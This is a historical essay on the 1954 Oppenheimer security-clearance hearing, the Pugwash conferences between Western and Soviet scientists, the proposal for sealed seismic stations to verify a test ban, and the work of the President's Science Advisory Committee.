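Oppenheimer made enemies easily. In 1949 Strauss wanted to stop exports of radioactive isotopes on military grounds, and he felt publicly humiliated when Oppenheimer told a congressional hearing that isotopes mattered more than vitamins but less than electronics. In 1951 and 1952 Oppenheimer took part in studies that favoured small battlefield weapons and air defence, which offended an Air Force built around long-range bombers. Early in 1953 a panel he chaired urged the government to be more candid with the public about the arms race, and the new president, Dwight Eisenhower, liked the idea. The online chronology *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* presents this as one more reason his opponents wanted him gone.

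Eisenhower had also promised to rid the government of subversives. His executive order of April 1953 required an official's employment to be "clearly consistent" with national security, so loyalty alone was no longer enough. That summer he made Strauss chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. Strauss told Eisenhower that he could not do the job if Oppenheimer had any connection with the programme.

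On 7 November 1953 William Borden, former chief aide to the congressional committee on atomic energy, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. FBI officials found that Borden had distorted many facts, but they still considered Oppenheimer a serious threat. Eisenhower, who feared that Senator Joseph McCarthy would get hold of the story, ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and all secrets on 3 December. A week later the Atomic Energy Commission voted unanimously to open proceedings.

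Strauss would have preferred that Oppenheimer resign quietly. On 21 December he and the commission's general manager, Kenneth Nichols, showed Oppenheimer the charges and gave him less than a day to decide whether to resign. Oppenheimer discussed the choice with two lawyers in an office that the FBI had bugged at Strauss's request. He refused, writing that resigning would mean agreeing "that I am not fit to serve this Government".

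The formal letter, *K. D. Nichols, General Manager, AEC, to J. R. Oppenheimer* (Nichols, 1953), followed on the 23rd and contained 24 allegations by the hearing board's count. Most concerned Communist friends, relatives and causes before 1943, which the security services had known about for years. In the last, Nichols alleged that Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb on moral and political grounds, had said it was not feasible, had discouraged other scientists from working on it, and had "definitely slowed down its development". In the same paragraph, Nichols quoted the estimate by Oppenheimer's committee that the bomb had a better than even chance of success, which is hard to reconcile with the allegation that he had said it was not feasible.

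The government could easily have avoided a hearing. Oppenheimer was by then only a consultant, and his contract and clearance would run out on 30 June 1954. His lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, suggested restoring the clearance and not consulting him before it expired, but Strauss and Nichols refused.

### The hearing

Strauss picked the three members of the board: Gordon Gray, a university president, Thomas Morgan, an industrialist, and Ward Evans, a chemist. He also brought in Roger Robb, an aggressive trial lawyer, to present the case against Oppenheimer. Before the hearing opened on 12 April, the board spent a week going through the FBI files with Robb, without Oppenheimer's lawyer, Garrison, present.

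Robb got his security clearance in eight days. Nichols later blamed Oppenheimer's lawyer, Garrison, for lacking one, because Garrison had declined to apply in February and changed his mind only on 26 March. But *Notes for Chapter Seventeen*, from Gregg Herken's book *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, records that Garrison had asked for clearance at their first meeting in January. Without clearance, Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see the secret documents that the board discussed. Nichols had also refused every document that Garrison requested in February. Robb had some of them declassified during the hearing and read them out while cross-examining Oppenheimer, who had no chance to prepare an answer.

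All this time the FBI was tapping Oppenheimer's telephones and listening to his conversations with his lawyers. An agent took at least 273 wiretap reports to Strauss or Robb in the first half of 1954. Strauss, who would also vote on the final decision, used them to advise Robb on how to handle witnesses, and later thanked the FBI for letting the commission know Oppenheimer's moves in advance. Robb dropped one of his own witnesses, an Air Force officer who had conceded there was no evidence that Oppenheimer had sabotaged a programme to detect foreign tests.

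The board heard 40 witnesses in four weeks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Special Oppenheimer Issue* (1954) counted 38 besides Oppenheimer and his wife. Thirty-six of them called him loyal, and only Borden directly accused him of disloyalty. Asked separately whether he was a security risk, 30 said no and 5 said yes. Rabi told the board that the country had an atomic bomb thanks to Oppenheimer and asked, "what more do you want, mermaids?" James Conant, a chemist who had signed the 1949 majority opinion, pointed out that secret sympathy for the Soviet Union should have shown up in Oppenheimer's other advice. Instead, Oppenheimer had repeatedly backed measures that harmed Soviet interests.

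Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, was a more difficult witness for the defence. He said he would be amazed if Oppenheimer ever did anything disloyal. But when Robb asked him about the wording of the Atomic Energy Act, which Groves read as excluding anyone who might be a danger, he answered, "I would not clear Dr. Oppenheimer today". *The petition that sought to clear Oppenheimer's name* (Jaeggli, 2022) repeats a claim by biographers that Strauss had threatened to accuse Groves of covering up Oppenheimer's lies.

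Teller also said that he believed Oppenheimer was loyal, but that he had often found Oppenheimer's actions confused and complicated and "would feel personally more secure if public matters would rest in other hands". He added that, judging by Oppenheimer's wisdom since 1945, it would be wiser not to grant clearance. This testimony is the most famous of the hearing, but it probably mattered less than Jaeggli suggests, who ranks it with Groves's as outweighing all the rest. The commission's final opinion listed six examples of bad character, all drawn from Oppenheimer's own statements or omissions.

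Oppenheimer was a poor witness. When Robb asked him about the 1949 report, he suggested that the committee had opposed only a crash programme. Robb then read him the sentence saying that a super bomb should never be produced. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* printed his answer, "It opposed the program." He said "Because I was an idiot" when asked why he had lied to a security officer in 1943.

### Loyalty, character and the hydrogen bomb

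The board reported on 27 May. Gray and Morgan voted against Oppenheimer, and Evans voted for him. The commissioners voted four to one against him on 29 June. These officials disagreed with one another more than their votes showed.

| | Loyalty | Character and associations | Hydrogen bomb advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and Morgan | Loyal and discreet | Disregarded security rules, open to influence, less than candid | Conduct "disturbing", whatever the motive |
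| Evans | Loyal | Little new since the commission cleared him in 1947 | Had not hindered the bomb |
| Strauss, Zuckert and Campbell | No finding of disloyalty | "Fundamental defects" of character, imprudent friendships | Entitled to his opinion |
| Murray | Disloyal | Broke the rules on associations and obstructed security officers | Mistaken, but no ground for removal |
| Smyth | Completely loyal | One inexcusable lie, 11 years earlier | Charges unsupported |

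Gray and Morgan accepted that Oppenheimer had not openly opposed the hydrogen bomb after Truman decided to build it. They complained that he had shown too little enthusiasm for the project, which they said would have gone faster if he had shown more. Garrison asked how a scientist could risk advising the government if a later board might weigh his enthusiasm for official policy.

A month later the hydrogen bomb was almost absent from the official grounds. The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) stated that neither the commissioners nor the board had attached importance to Oppenheimer's opinions in the 1949 debate. That was untrue of the board, which had made his conduct over the bomb one of its four reasons. Scientists had protested about this point for weeks before the commissioners wrote, and the protests very likely influenced their choice of grounds. The 1949 advice still appeared among the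 commissioners' six examples of bad character. Before the October meeting Seaborg had written to Oppenheimer that he could not conclude the country should refuse to build the bomb. Oppenheimer had left this out of his report and later called the committee "surprisingly unanimous".

Thomas Murray was the only commissioner to call Oppenheimer disloyal. Murray (1954), in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, redefined loyalty as exact obedience to security regulations, so that even innocent meetings with Communists violated it. Yet he also defended scientific dissent more strongly than anyone else in the majority. He wrote that a government could command a citizen's service but not his enthusiasm, and that security law must never create a "crime of opinion".

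The dissenting commissioner, Henry Smyth, was a physicist. In *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, Smyth (1954) wrote that the security system was "nothing to worship" and held that the only question was whether Oppenheimer would reveal secrets. Investigators had followed him and read his mail for much of 11 years without finding that he had revealed any. Smyth thought most of the supposed lies were lapses of memory or came from a garbled transcript.

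### The case for the ruling

A reasonable official could still have voted against Oppenheimer, because the government can withhold a clearance without proving a crime. The best grounds for doubt came from the Chevalier incident.

In late 1942 or early 1943 Haakon Chevalier, a friend who taught French at Berkeley, told Oppenheimer of a way to pass technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, but he waited about eight months before telling security officers. In August 1943 he gave Colonel Boris Pash a detailed story about three approaches but would not name Chevalier. He named him only in December, when Groves ordered him to. He told the FBI in 1946 that the story had been false, and in 1954 he agreed under oath that it was a "whole fabrication and tissue of lies". The commissioners pointed out that he had either lied to security officers in 1943, which was a crime, or committed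 perjury in 1954. He also admitted that withholding the name had impeded an espionage investigation.

In 1943 Oppenheimer told a security officer that his former student Joseph Weinberg was a Communist, but in 1950 he told the FBI that he had not known this until it became public. He visited Chevalier in Paris in December 1953. His contacts in the party may have been closer than he admitted. On a page for his book, Brotherhood of the Bomb, Herken maintains that Oppenheimer was both a Communist and loyal, a combination that the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, considered impossible.

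The historian Alex Wellerstein (2022), in *Oppenheimer*, calls the hearing a politically motivated sham, but he finds it very hard to say that Oppenheimer had met the standards for a nuclear clearance in 1954. He doubts that the director of a weapons laboratory could get away with Oppenheimer's conduct today. A government that excused it would seem to be telling its staff that they may lie to security officers.

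Officials had already excused the Chevalier incident, which weakens this defence. Groves and his security officer knew about Chevalier in 1943 and kept Oppenheimer on. The five commissioners, including Strauss, unanimously cleared him in 1947 after reading a file that included the incident. The 1954 majority replied that the hearing had brought out important new facts. It had brought out some, such as the Seaborg letter, but the worst lie was 11 years old and Oppenheimer had confessed to it in 1946.

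The ruling against Oppenheimer might have been defensible if officials had applied the same standard to everyone, but another case shows that they hadn't. In early 1953 the Princeton physicist John Wheeler, a strong supporter of the hydrogen bomb who was working on it, mislaid top-secret material about the bomb on a trip. Borden had given him the material while compiling a history that blamed Oppenheimer for delays. Eisenhower was furious, but Wheeler kept his clearance. Oppenheimer lost his even though he hadn't mislaid any documents.

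### The order of 2022

In 2022 the director of Los Alamos and eight of his predecessors asked the Department of Energy, which had inherited the commission's work, to nullify the decision and apologize. Leaders of the American Physical Society also wrote to the department. On 16 December the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision. *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (Granholm, 2022) described a flawed process that had violated the commission's own regulations. In the order, she called these failures material to the fairness of the case but did not reconsider its substantive merits.

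Wellerstein called this "vacated but not vindicated". He thinks the commission would probably have revoked the clearance even if it had followed its rules. He considers it sensible that Granholm focused on procedure, which avoided telling today's clearance holders that lying to investigators is acceptable. She did go slightly further. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, she noted that the decision seemed to be mainly about discrediting Oppenheimer in public debates over nuclear weapons, and wrote that such motives have no place in the clearance system. The order had no practical effect, since Oppenheimer had died in 1967.

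### Whether the hearing silenced physicists

Physicists protested at once. At Los Alamos, Fred Ribe, three years out of his doctorate, sent a petition to nearly 3,000 mail stops in the laboratory and had 282 signatures within a day. Eventually 494 people signed, more than half of the scientific staff. At the Argonne laboratory near Chicago, 214 scientists sent their own letter. Physics Today's *Planning reactions to the Oppenheimer security-clearance review* (2026) reproduces two statements that the American Physical Society drafted in advance, one for each outcome. In the version issued on 12 June, the society's council warned that an adviser who feared for his clearance might give advice that was "politically safe rather than technically valid".

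Strauss assured Los Alamos that the commission did not want "yes men", and later visited to repair relations. Staff told him that he had created a serious morale problem. Many former colleagues shunned Teller. Some outsiders changed their minds. The critic Diana Trilling, a firm anti-Stalinist, had suspected Oppenheimer's motives, but she wrote in *The Oppenheimer Case*, published in Partisan Review, that the transcript had convinced her his old politics had nothing to do with his view of the bomb.

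The careers of the people most involved do not support the common claim that the hearing silenced American scientists. Rabi had opposed the hydrogen bomb in stronger moral language than Oppenheimer and had defended him before the board, yet he chaired the General Advisory Committee until 1956. Hans Bethe, the Physical Society's president in 1954, later advised Eisenhower on a nuclear test ban. None of the other seven who had advised against the bomb in October 1949 lost a clearance over that advice. Of the petition's signers, Ribe rose to lead a division at Los Alamos and Harold Agnew became the laboratory's director. The signers had warned that defence laboratories would struggle to recruit good scientists, but no exodus from Los Alamos followed.

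Most of the evidence of a chilling effect comes from people with less to protect them. When Wellerstein's colleague Ed Friedman tried to organize a protest as an undergraduate at MIT, his professors told him to keep his head down if he wanted to avoid political trouble. The Illinois chapter of the Federation of American Scientists predicted, half joking, that physicists would soon be charged with having associated with Oppenheimer. But as Aidinoff and Kaiser stress, loyalty investigations had been hurting younger physicists for years before 1954, so the effect of this one case is difficult to isolate. The Physical Society's warning was plausible but hard to test, because softened advice leaves little trace.

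Oppenheimer's removal deprived officials of their most persuasive sceptic about large bombs. Teller kept his access and gained influence, though he lost friends. In June 1957 Strauss took Teller and Lawrence to the White House, where they argued for continuing nuclear tests. Physicists who disagreed could still make their case, but Strauss had a good deal of control over whom the president met.

Oppenheimer largely withdrew from the debate about nuclear weapons after 1954, though he could have said much more. He was still director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and he had been arguing for more openness about the weapons since at least 1950. Wellerstein thinks someone with a different temperament would have told the commission to keep its clearance and campaigned from outside. Albert Einstein reportedly said that Oppenheimer's trouble was that he loved a woman who did not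 love him, the US government. The commission gave Oppenheimer its Fermi Award in 1963 but never restored his clearance. By then other physicists, including several who had never held a clearance, had been meeting Soviet colleagues for six years to discuss the dangers he could no longer raise in Washington.

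## The Pugwash conferences and the Cold War states

After Oppenheimer lost his security clearance, physicists who kept meeting Soviet colleagues did so mainly at the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, named after a fishing village in Nova Scotia. The organisers wanted to stop the nuclear arms race and thought private talks between scientists from both sides would help. They needed passports, visas and money to hold these talks, but not security clearances. The Communist Party chose the Soviet guests.

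### The Manifesto and the first meeting

The conferences grew out of a statement that the philosopher Bertrand Russell read to journalists in London on 9 July 1955. A year earlier, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific had poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Russell argued that somebody would certainly use nuclear weapons in any future world war, so governments should admit that war could no longer serve their purposes. He called on scientists to "assemble in conference" to assess the danger. Albert Einstein signed the statement shortly before he died. Pugwash's *London Launch of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) quotes another signatory, the physicist Joseph Rotblat, calling it Einstein's last message.

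Eleven people, most of them Nobel laureates, signed the Russell-Einstein Manifesto. They included the French communist Frédéric Joliot-Curie and a Polish physicist, but nobody from the Soviet Union. Russell had sent a draft to the Soviet physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, who replied, with the approval of party leaders, that he would want a meeting and a chance to edit the text first.

It took two more years to hold the conference, a delay that McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* attributes to organisational and political difficulties. Money was one of them. *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020), a collection by several historians, describes how Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist, offered within days to pay for everything if the scientists met at his lodge in Pugwash. The shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis made a similar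 offer for Monte Carlo. Russell turned both down and planned a meeting in New Delhi for January 1957, but the Suez crisis disrupted travel and he took up Eaton's offer after all. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries came to the lodge that July. Eaton paid the full cost of the first two conferences, and his staff typed the papers and sent out the proceedings.

Pugwash's rules were informal but strict. A small Continuing Committee, at first Russell and four scientists, decided whom to invite, and nobody could join as a member. Participants came as individuals, "representing nobody but ourselves" as Rotblat put it, and were not to attribute remarks to their speakers outside the room. They read each other's papers in advance, argued around a table for several days, and could talk privately in small side rooms.

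Kraft and Sachse call the idea that scientists could set aside their nationality a useful myth. In practice, delegates often argued along national lines. At Baden in Austria in 1959, for example, American and Soviet participants blamed each other for the stalled test-ban negotiations. But the myth gave delegates a reason to come back after a bad meeting.

### Suspicion in Washington

American officials had been restricting scientists' travel for years. In 1952 the State Department refused the chemist Linus Pauling a passport to attend a scientific meeting in London. It refused him again in 1954 and issued one only after he won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In 1958 the Supreme Court ruled in *Kent v. Dulles* that Congress had never authorized the department to withhold passports because of a citizen's beliefs or associations.

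That ruling did not help foreigners. The same year, according to a chapter by the historian Paul Rubinson in Kraft and Sachse, American officials delayed a visa for the French scientist Michel Magat until he had missed the conference in Vermont where he was due to speak. Magat suspected that his "pacifist activities" were the reason and asked whether Pugwash should hold meetings in the United States at all. After meeting in Vermont in 1961, Pugwash did not meet in the country again until 1970.

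Pauling got into more serious trouble over a petition to end nuclear tests, which he started in May 1957. Gronlund (2023) reports in *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* that 2,000 American scientists signed it within two weeks. He took it to the United Nations in January 1958 with 9,235 signatures from around the world, and the total later passed 11,000. The Senate Internal Security Subcommittee summoned him in 1960 and asked whether Communists had helped. On 21 June it ordered him to name the people who had collected signatures.

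Pauling was willing to discuss the signatories, whose names he had already made public, but he refused to name the helpers. He said that many of them were young and would face reprisals. By refusing, he risked a conviction for contempt of Congress, but the subcommittee called him back in October and then let the matter drop. He received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1963. His reputation gave him much more protection from the senators than the helpers had, and a young chemist who read about the case would have had good reason not to circulate the next petition in a laboratory.

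In 1961 the staff of the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee published a 139-page analysis of Pugwash. A newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists reprinted its 15 conclusions. The staff wrote that the Soviet delegates were disciplined party representatives with far more political experience than the Americans, who "had no clear understanding" of how the Soviet Academy of Sciences answered to the party. They also complained about the secrecy of the proceedings, which nobody had published in the United States although Khrushchev had received a copy. A second staff analysis, *Pugwash Conferences Revisited* (1964), returned to Soviet attempts to influence the meetings.

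The staff were largely right about the Soviet delegates, as the archives later showed, but wrong about the Americans. The Western organisers knew their guests were close to the Kremlin and invited them mainly for that reason.

The accusations still kept American donors away, and the American group was always short of money. It also gave up its most generous patron, Eaton, who had become a friend of Khrushchev, praised him in the press and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. That autumn the three American members of the Continuing Committee announced in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Eaton could no longer pay for conferences and could attend only as a guest. The Federation of American Scientists told its members that the committee had declined even his secretarial help for the next meeting. No official had ordered any of this. Meanwhile, some people on the European left believed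 that the CIA controlled the American group, whose members seem to have worried more about that charge than about the charge of communism.

### Delegates chosen in Moscow

The Soviet state controlled its participants much more directly. The leadership of the party's Central Committee approved the four-man delegation to the first conference. Three were scientists from the Academy, led by its vice-president, the chemist Aleksandr Topchiev. The fourth, Vladimir Pavlichenko, was officially an interpreter but also monitored the meeting for the KGB.

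The historian Fabian Lüscher, in another chapter of Kraft and Sachse, describes the written directives the delegates carried. For the second conference, in Canada in spring 1958, these ran to 12 pages. The delegates were to mention Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, as a reminder of what Soviet rockets could do. They were also to blame nuclear weapons for the dangers of radiation and say that civilian nuclear power posed none. At the third conference, they were to get the participants to condemn American and British actions in the Middle East. At Baden, they were to dismiss Western objections about verifying compliance with a test ban.

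The party also used the meetings at home. In August 1957 it had 198 scientists sign a statement that backed the latest Soviet proposal on testing and mentioned Pugwash with approval. A month later it gathered more than 2,000 scientists and scholars in a Moscow hall, where a Nobel laureate told them that the government shared their views on nuclear weapons.

Topchiev was loyal, but he also brought Western scientists' ideas to the Soviet leadership. In June 1958 he and the two heads of the Soviet nuclear programme, Igor Kurchatov and Efim Slavskii, proposed to Khrushchev that a small group of American scientists come to Moscow for unofficial talks on disarmament. Leo Szilard had suggested the talks at the second Pugwash conference. The party leadership agreed, but no such meeting took place that year. In 1959 Topchiev passed Khrushchev a paper in which Szilard argued for a stable balance of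 nuclear threats. He told the Central Committee that it amounted to a "cynical price list" of cities to destroy. He advised against printing it in the Soviet press, because the editors would have to attack it and that would offend a useful colleague. Topchiev had shown the leaders an argument that contradicted their policy without taking any risk himself.

The physicist Andrei Sakharov took more risks. He had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, and as a weapons scientist he could not meet foreigners. In 1961, at a meeting of the programme's leaders, he told Khrushchev that most of the large tests planned were unnecessary. In *Not just Oppenheimer*, von Hippel (2024) quotes Khrushchev's reply as Sakharov remembered it: "I'd be a jellyfish and not Chairman of the Council of Ministers" if he listened to such people. Sakharov kept his job then, but lost it in 1968 after his essay calling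 for intellectual freedom and cooperation with the West appeared abroad. When he won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975, the government would not let him travel to Oslo.

In January 1980 Sakharov condemned the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan to foreign reporters. The authorities seized him on a Moscow street and flew him to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners, where they kept him under guard for almost seven years without a trial. A Soviet physicist could privately tell the head of government that he was wrong, but could not keep saying so publicly. The Academy of Sciences never expelled Sakharov.

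### How officials came round

American officials were slow to see any use in Pugwash. In March 1960 Eugene Rabinowitch, its main American organiser, tried to win over Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, who wrote in his diary that he was "not at all sure" of the value of the conferences. Some scientists had doubts too. Of the 66 members of the US National Academy of Sciences who answered a survey by Rabinowitch, 13 opposed the meetings because they distrusted Soviet intentions.

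Attitudes changed after the Moscow conference in late 1960. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who attended, told the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work with the incoming president, John F. Kennedy, on a test ban. Kennedy then made Wiesner his science adviser. In 1987 Wiesner wrote that his contacts with Soviet scientists had been "very important" to him in the White House. Over the following years the American and British governments sent policy advisers and defence officials to the conferences, and participants included Henry Kissinger and Solly Zuckerman, a British scientific adviser.

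Kraft and Sachse connect this change to a wider loss of confidence in formal diplomacy. At the official talks in Geneva, anything a negotiator said counted as his government's position, so even mentioning a possible compromise was a concession. At Pugwash, an adviser could suggest an idea and his government could deny it later. People now call this Track II diplomacy. Pugwash gave Moscow the same advantage, as well as a respectable audience for its propaganda.

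### The sealed seismic stations

Nine of the first eleven Pugwash conferences discussed a nuclear test ban, and the hardest problem was always detecting underground tests. An explosion in the atmosphere spreads radioactive debris that other countries can collect. An underground explosion may release nothing except seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

Seismologists distinguished underground explosions from earthquakes mainly by depth and by the direction in which the ground first moved. Nobody can bury a bomb tens of kilometres down, so a source that deep must be an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outwards, so the first wave should arrive as a push at every station. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so some stations record a push first and others a pull. Both methods work well for strong signals, but when a signal is weak, background noise at a distant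 station can hide the first movement, and the estimate of depth becomes unreliable.

In 1958 Eastern and Western experts met in Geneva and designed a worldwide network of about 170 staffed stations on land. They estimated that even with this network, there would be between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from a five-kiloton explosion, about a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Then new American test data suggested that underground explosions gave weaker signals than the experts had assumed. Physicists also worked out that a country could muffle a test by setting off the bomb inside a large cavity.

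To settle a doubtful case, inspectors had to visit the site and drill for radioactive debris. The United States therefore wanted the right to a number of inspections each year. Soviet leaders regarded inspectors as spies. Because the Soviet Union had fewer weapons, it benefited greatly from keeping the locations of its bases and missiles secret, so the objection was not just an excuse, although it would also have suited a government that planned to cheat.

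At the tenth Pugwash conference, in London in September 1962, a group of American and Soviet scientists proposed that an international body supply sealed automatic seismographs, soon known as "black boxes". The host country would install them at agreed sites, so no foreigner would have to live there. Each box would record ground movements against an accurate clock, and the host would return it at intervals so that the international body could check the seals and read the record. A record would have been hard to forge, because large earthquakes show up on seismographs all over the world, and each would have to appear on the false record at the right time and strength.

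Boxes inside the Soviet Union would have been much closer to suspicious events than any foreign station, so they would have picked up clearer signals and located the source more accurately. That would have left fewer doubtful cases. But the boxes could not detect radioactivity, so they could not prove that a tremor came from a bomb. The scientists' proposal reduced the number of inspections needed, but the governments still had to agree on that number.

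Khrushchev took up the idea within three months. In a letter to Kennedy on 19 December 1962, he offered three automatic stations on Soviet territory and two or three inspections a year. Kennedy's negotiators wanted more stations and eight to ten inspections, which they later reduced to seven. Khrushchev felt cheated because he believed an American negotiator had already told Soviet officials that a few inspections would be enough. The Americans denied making such an offer. Unrecorded conversations allow such misunderstandings, and this one made a compromise harder.

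The two sides never closed the gap. In Moscow in August 1963, they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each country could monitor the others from outside their borders. The treaty allowed underground tests, so the boxes were not needed.

The idea of tamper-resistant seismic stations survived. In the late 1970s American, British and Soviet negotiators planned to use them to monitor a complete test ban, but never finished the treaty. In the 1980s scientists again helped settle an argument about verification, this time over a treaty limiting the size of underground tests. Gronlund credits a few American and Soviet physicists with a joint experiment in 1988, in which each country let the other measure one of its explosions. The experiment showed that seismic readings were good enough to verify the limit, and both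 countries ratified the treaty. The network that now monitors the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 includes many unattended, tamper-resistant seismic stations.

### How much influence Pugwash had

Emanuel Adler is one of two political scientists who have made the most careful case that Pugwash mattered. *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) traces the idea of arms control to a group of American strategists and scientists in the late 1950s. They thought the superpowers should keep some nuclear weapons but make sure that neither side could gain by striking first. The Kennedy administration adopted the idea, and scientists then helped bring it to the Soviet Union. Adler described Pugwash as a "switchboard" that connected people. He was applying Haas's theory of epistemic communities, though Kraft and Sachse think Pugwash only partly fits the theory.

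In *Unarmed Forces* (1999) and earlier articles, Matthew Evangelista used a "paradox of state strength" to explain why contacts between Western and Soviet scientists could change Soviet policy. Western scientists could speak freely and approach many officials, but many other people could block their proposals. Soviet scientists had little freedom and few ways to reach officials, but if they persuaded a handful of leaders, the policy changed.

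The strongest evidence of Pugwash's influence on the 1963 treaty is how quickly Khrushchev adopted the black boxes. Gronlund's claim that the meetings laid the groundwork for the treaty is too generous, since the governments reached agreement by dropping the question on which the Pugwash scientists had worked hardest. Public anger about fallout and the fright of the Cuban missile crisis better explain the timing. There were also other go-betweens, including the magazine editor Norman Cousins, who carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev from October 1962 to August 1963. Rubinson regards the period around the treaty as the peak of Pugwash's influence in Washington. He finds that its American scientists had access to Eisenhower's science advisers in the late 1950s but seem to have influenced policy only intermittently. The scientists probably had more influence on Khrushchev's December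 1962 offer than on the treaty signed in August 1963.

The case is stronger for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which strictly limited defences against long-range missiles. From the mid-1960s, several American scientists argued that such defences would only lead the other side to build more missiles. They made this argument at Pugwash and in a smaller Soviet-American study group that grew out of it in 1964. Washington was divided on the question, and the scientists' Soviet colleagues at first thought the argument was absurd. So did the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who insisted at a summit in 1967 that defensive weapons saved lives. Five years later, his government signed a treaty based on the American scientists' argument. Von Hippel cites a report to the Soviet Academy by its vice-president, Mikhail Millionshchikov, who credited the treaty to these informal talks.

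Millionshchikov had helped to run the talks, so he was not a neutral judge of them. Soviet leaders also had their own reasons to limit defences. Their system around Moscow was expensive and not very accurate, and the United States was about to build one that might be better, so they might well have chosen limits without any influence from foreign physicists. But they could also have responded by building more interceptors, as their earlier views implied. The talks gave them a worked-out argument for limits instead, made by Soviet scientists they trusted.

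Kraft and Sachse doubt that anyone can measure influence of this kind. The talks depended on confidentiality, and Pugwash scientists preferred to settle sensitive matters face to face or by telephone. Many government files are also still secret.

### What the scientists gave up for access

The Western scientists gave up less independence than the Senate staff feared. They chose their own topics, and no government wrote their papers. But they did give up some of their freedom to warn the public. They kept the frankest discussions private and used the word "peace" carefully because Western officials associated it with Soviet propaganda. By the early 1960s the Continuing Committee regarded Russell, Pauling and Szilard as troublesome, and all three became less involved. Russell had started the enterprise, and Pauling had done more than almost anyone to publicize scientists' objections to nuclear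 testing.

In return they got access that officials could take away. Lyndon Johnson distrusted scientists, and his administration largely cut its ties with the American group. Rubinson thinks accusations of communism encouraged the break, even though the scientists had been careful for years, partly to avoid such accusations.

A group can still be useful when a government controls one of its delegations, but only for some purposes. The Americans needed Topchiev to tell them what Moscow might accept and to put arguments to Khrushchev, and a more independent man would have been worse at both. They did not need his honest personal opinion on Hungary or Berlin, which he could not give. The arrangement worked best on technical questions, because an American seismologist could check a claim about first motion regardless of who had approved the speaker's travel.

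The Pugwash conferences were no use for finding out what Soviet scientists thought, because Topchiev was never going to put the ones who most wanted to speak for themselves on his list. The Soviet signatures on a unanimous conference statement showed that the party had no objection, and readers who took them as independent expert agreement were mistaken.

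## The White House science advisers abolished in 1973

Jerome Wiesner and George Kistiakowsky were White House science advisers when they judged the Pugwash meetings. They also chaired the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), a group of outside scientists who had advised presidents in secret since 1957. In the winter of 1972 to 1973, Richard Nixon abolished the committee, along with the science adviser's post and office. The members no longer had a meeting where the president's staff heard them, but they remained free to publish and speak. Unlike Oppenheimer, whose loyalty the Atomic Energy Commission investigated in 1954, they faced no loyalty investigation.

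### A committee with access to secrets

When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957, Eisenhower already had a small scientific committee in an office that dealt with war production. According to a history held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, this committee was the White House's only source of independent scientific advice. Within about a month, Eisenhower moved it into the White House and made James Killian, the president of MIT, his full-time science adviser. *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik* (Rigden, 2007) describes the next three years as a short period in which scientists had direct access to a president who wanted their advice.

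Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who had helped to design the first hydrogen bomb, served two four-year terms on the committee. Garwin (2012) recalls in *Experience with the President's Science Advisory Committee* that 18 members met for two days each month, and about a dozen panels of 10 to 15 people did the detailed work. All the members had high-level security clearances. They worked part-time and kept their jobs at universities and companies, so they could annoy the president at less risk than his own staff. In 1962 Kennedy gave the president's science adviser a staff, the Office of Science and Technology. Congress funded the office and could question its director.

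Some of the committee's most important early work concerned nuclear tests. In spring 1958 a panel under Hans Bethe studied whether the United States could detect Soviet tests, and Killian then told Eisenhower that a halt to testing would favour the Americans, who were ahead in weapon design. Although the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission opposed a ban, within weeks Eisenhower proposed the conference of Eastern and Western experts that met in Geneva that summer. Garwin recalls that Eisenhower considered his failure to get a complete ban his greatest failure.

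A decade later another panel reviewed the safety of underground tests and wrote that the public should not have to accept risks from "purely internal governmental decisions" if officials could safely release the facts. Officials withheld the report for a year, until the Senate Foreign Relations Committee forced its release.

The committee's influence was uneven even when it had full access. In 1969 Garwin complained to his colleagues that Chester Cooper, who had worked on Vietnam for the president's national security adviser, had not known the committee existed, even though three PSAC panels were studying the war at the time.

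### Missile defence

Each year the Army had a missile defence system ready to deploy, and PSAC's Strategic Military Panel sent the president a top-secret memo explaining how an attacker could beat it. The system used radar to track incoming warheads and nuclear-armed interceptors to destroy them. Space has no air to slow a light object, so a cheap balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, and radar may not be able to tell them apart. Air resistance separates the two when they re-enter the atmosphere, but that leaves the defenders very little time. An attacker could also blind the radars with a high-altitude nuclear explosion, or send more warheads than there were interceptors.

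Lyndon Johnson ordered a limited system anyway in September 1967. The following March, Garwin and Bethe, both still government advisers, published the argument against it in *Scientific American*. The Defense Department had looked over an earlier version of the article, written as a talk. Bethe recalled spending ten days on the telephone getting officials to clear the talk, while Garwin recalled submitting it for comment, not clearance.

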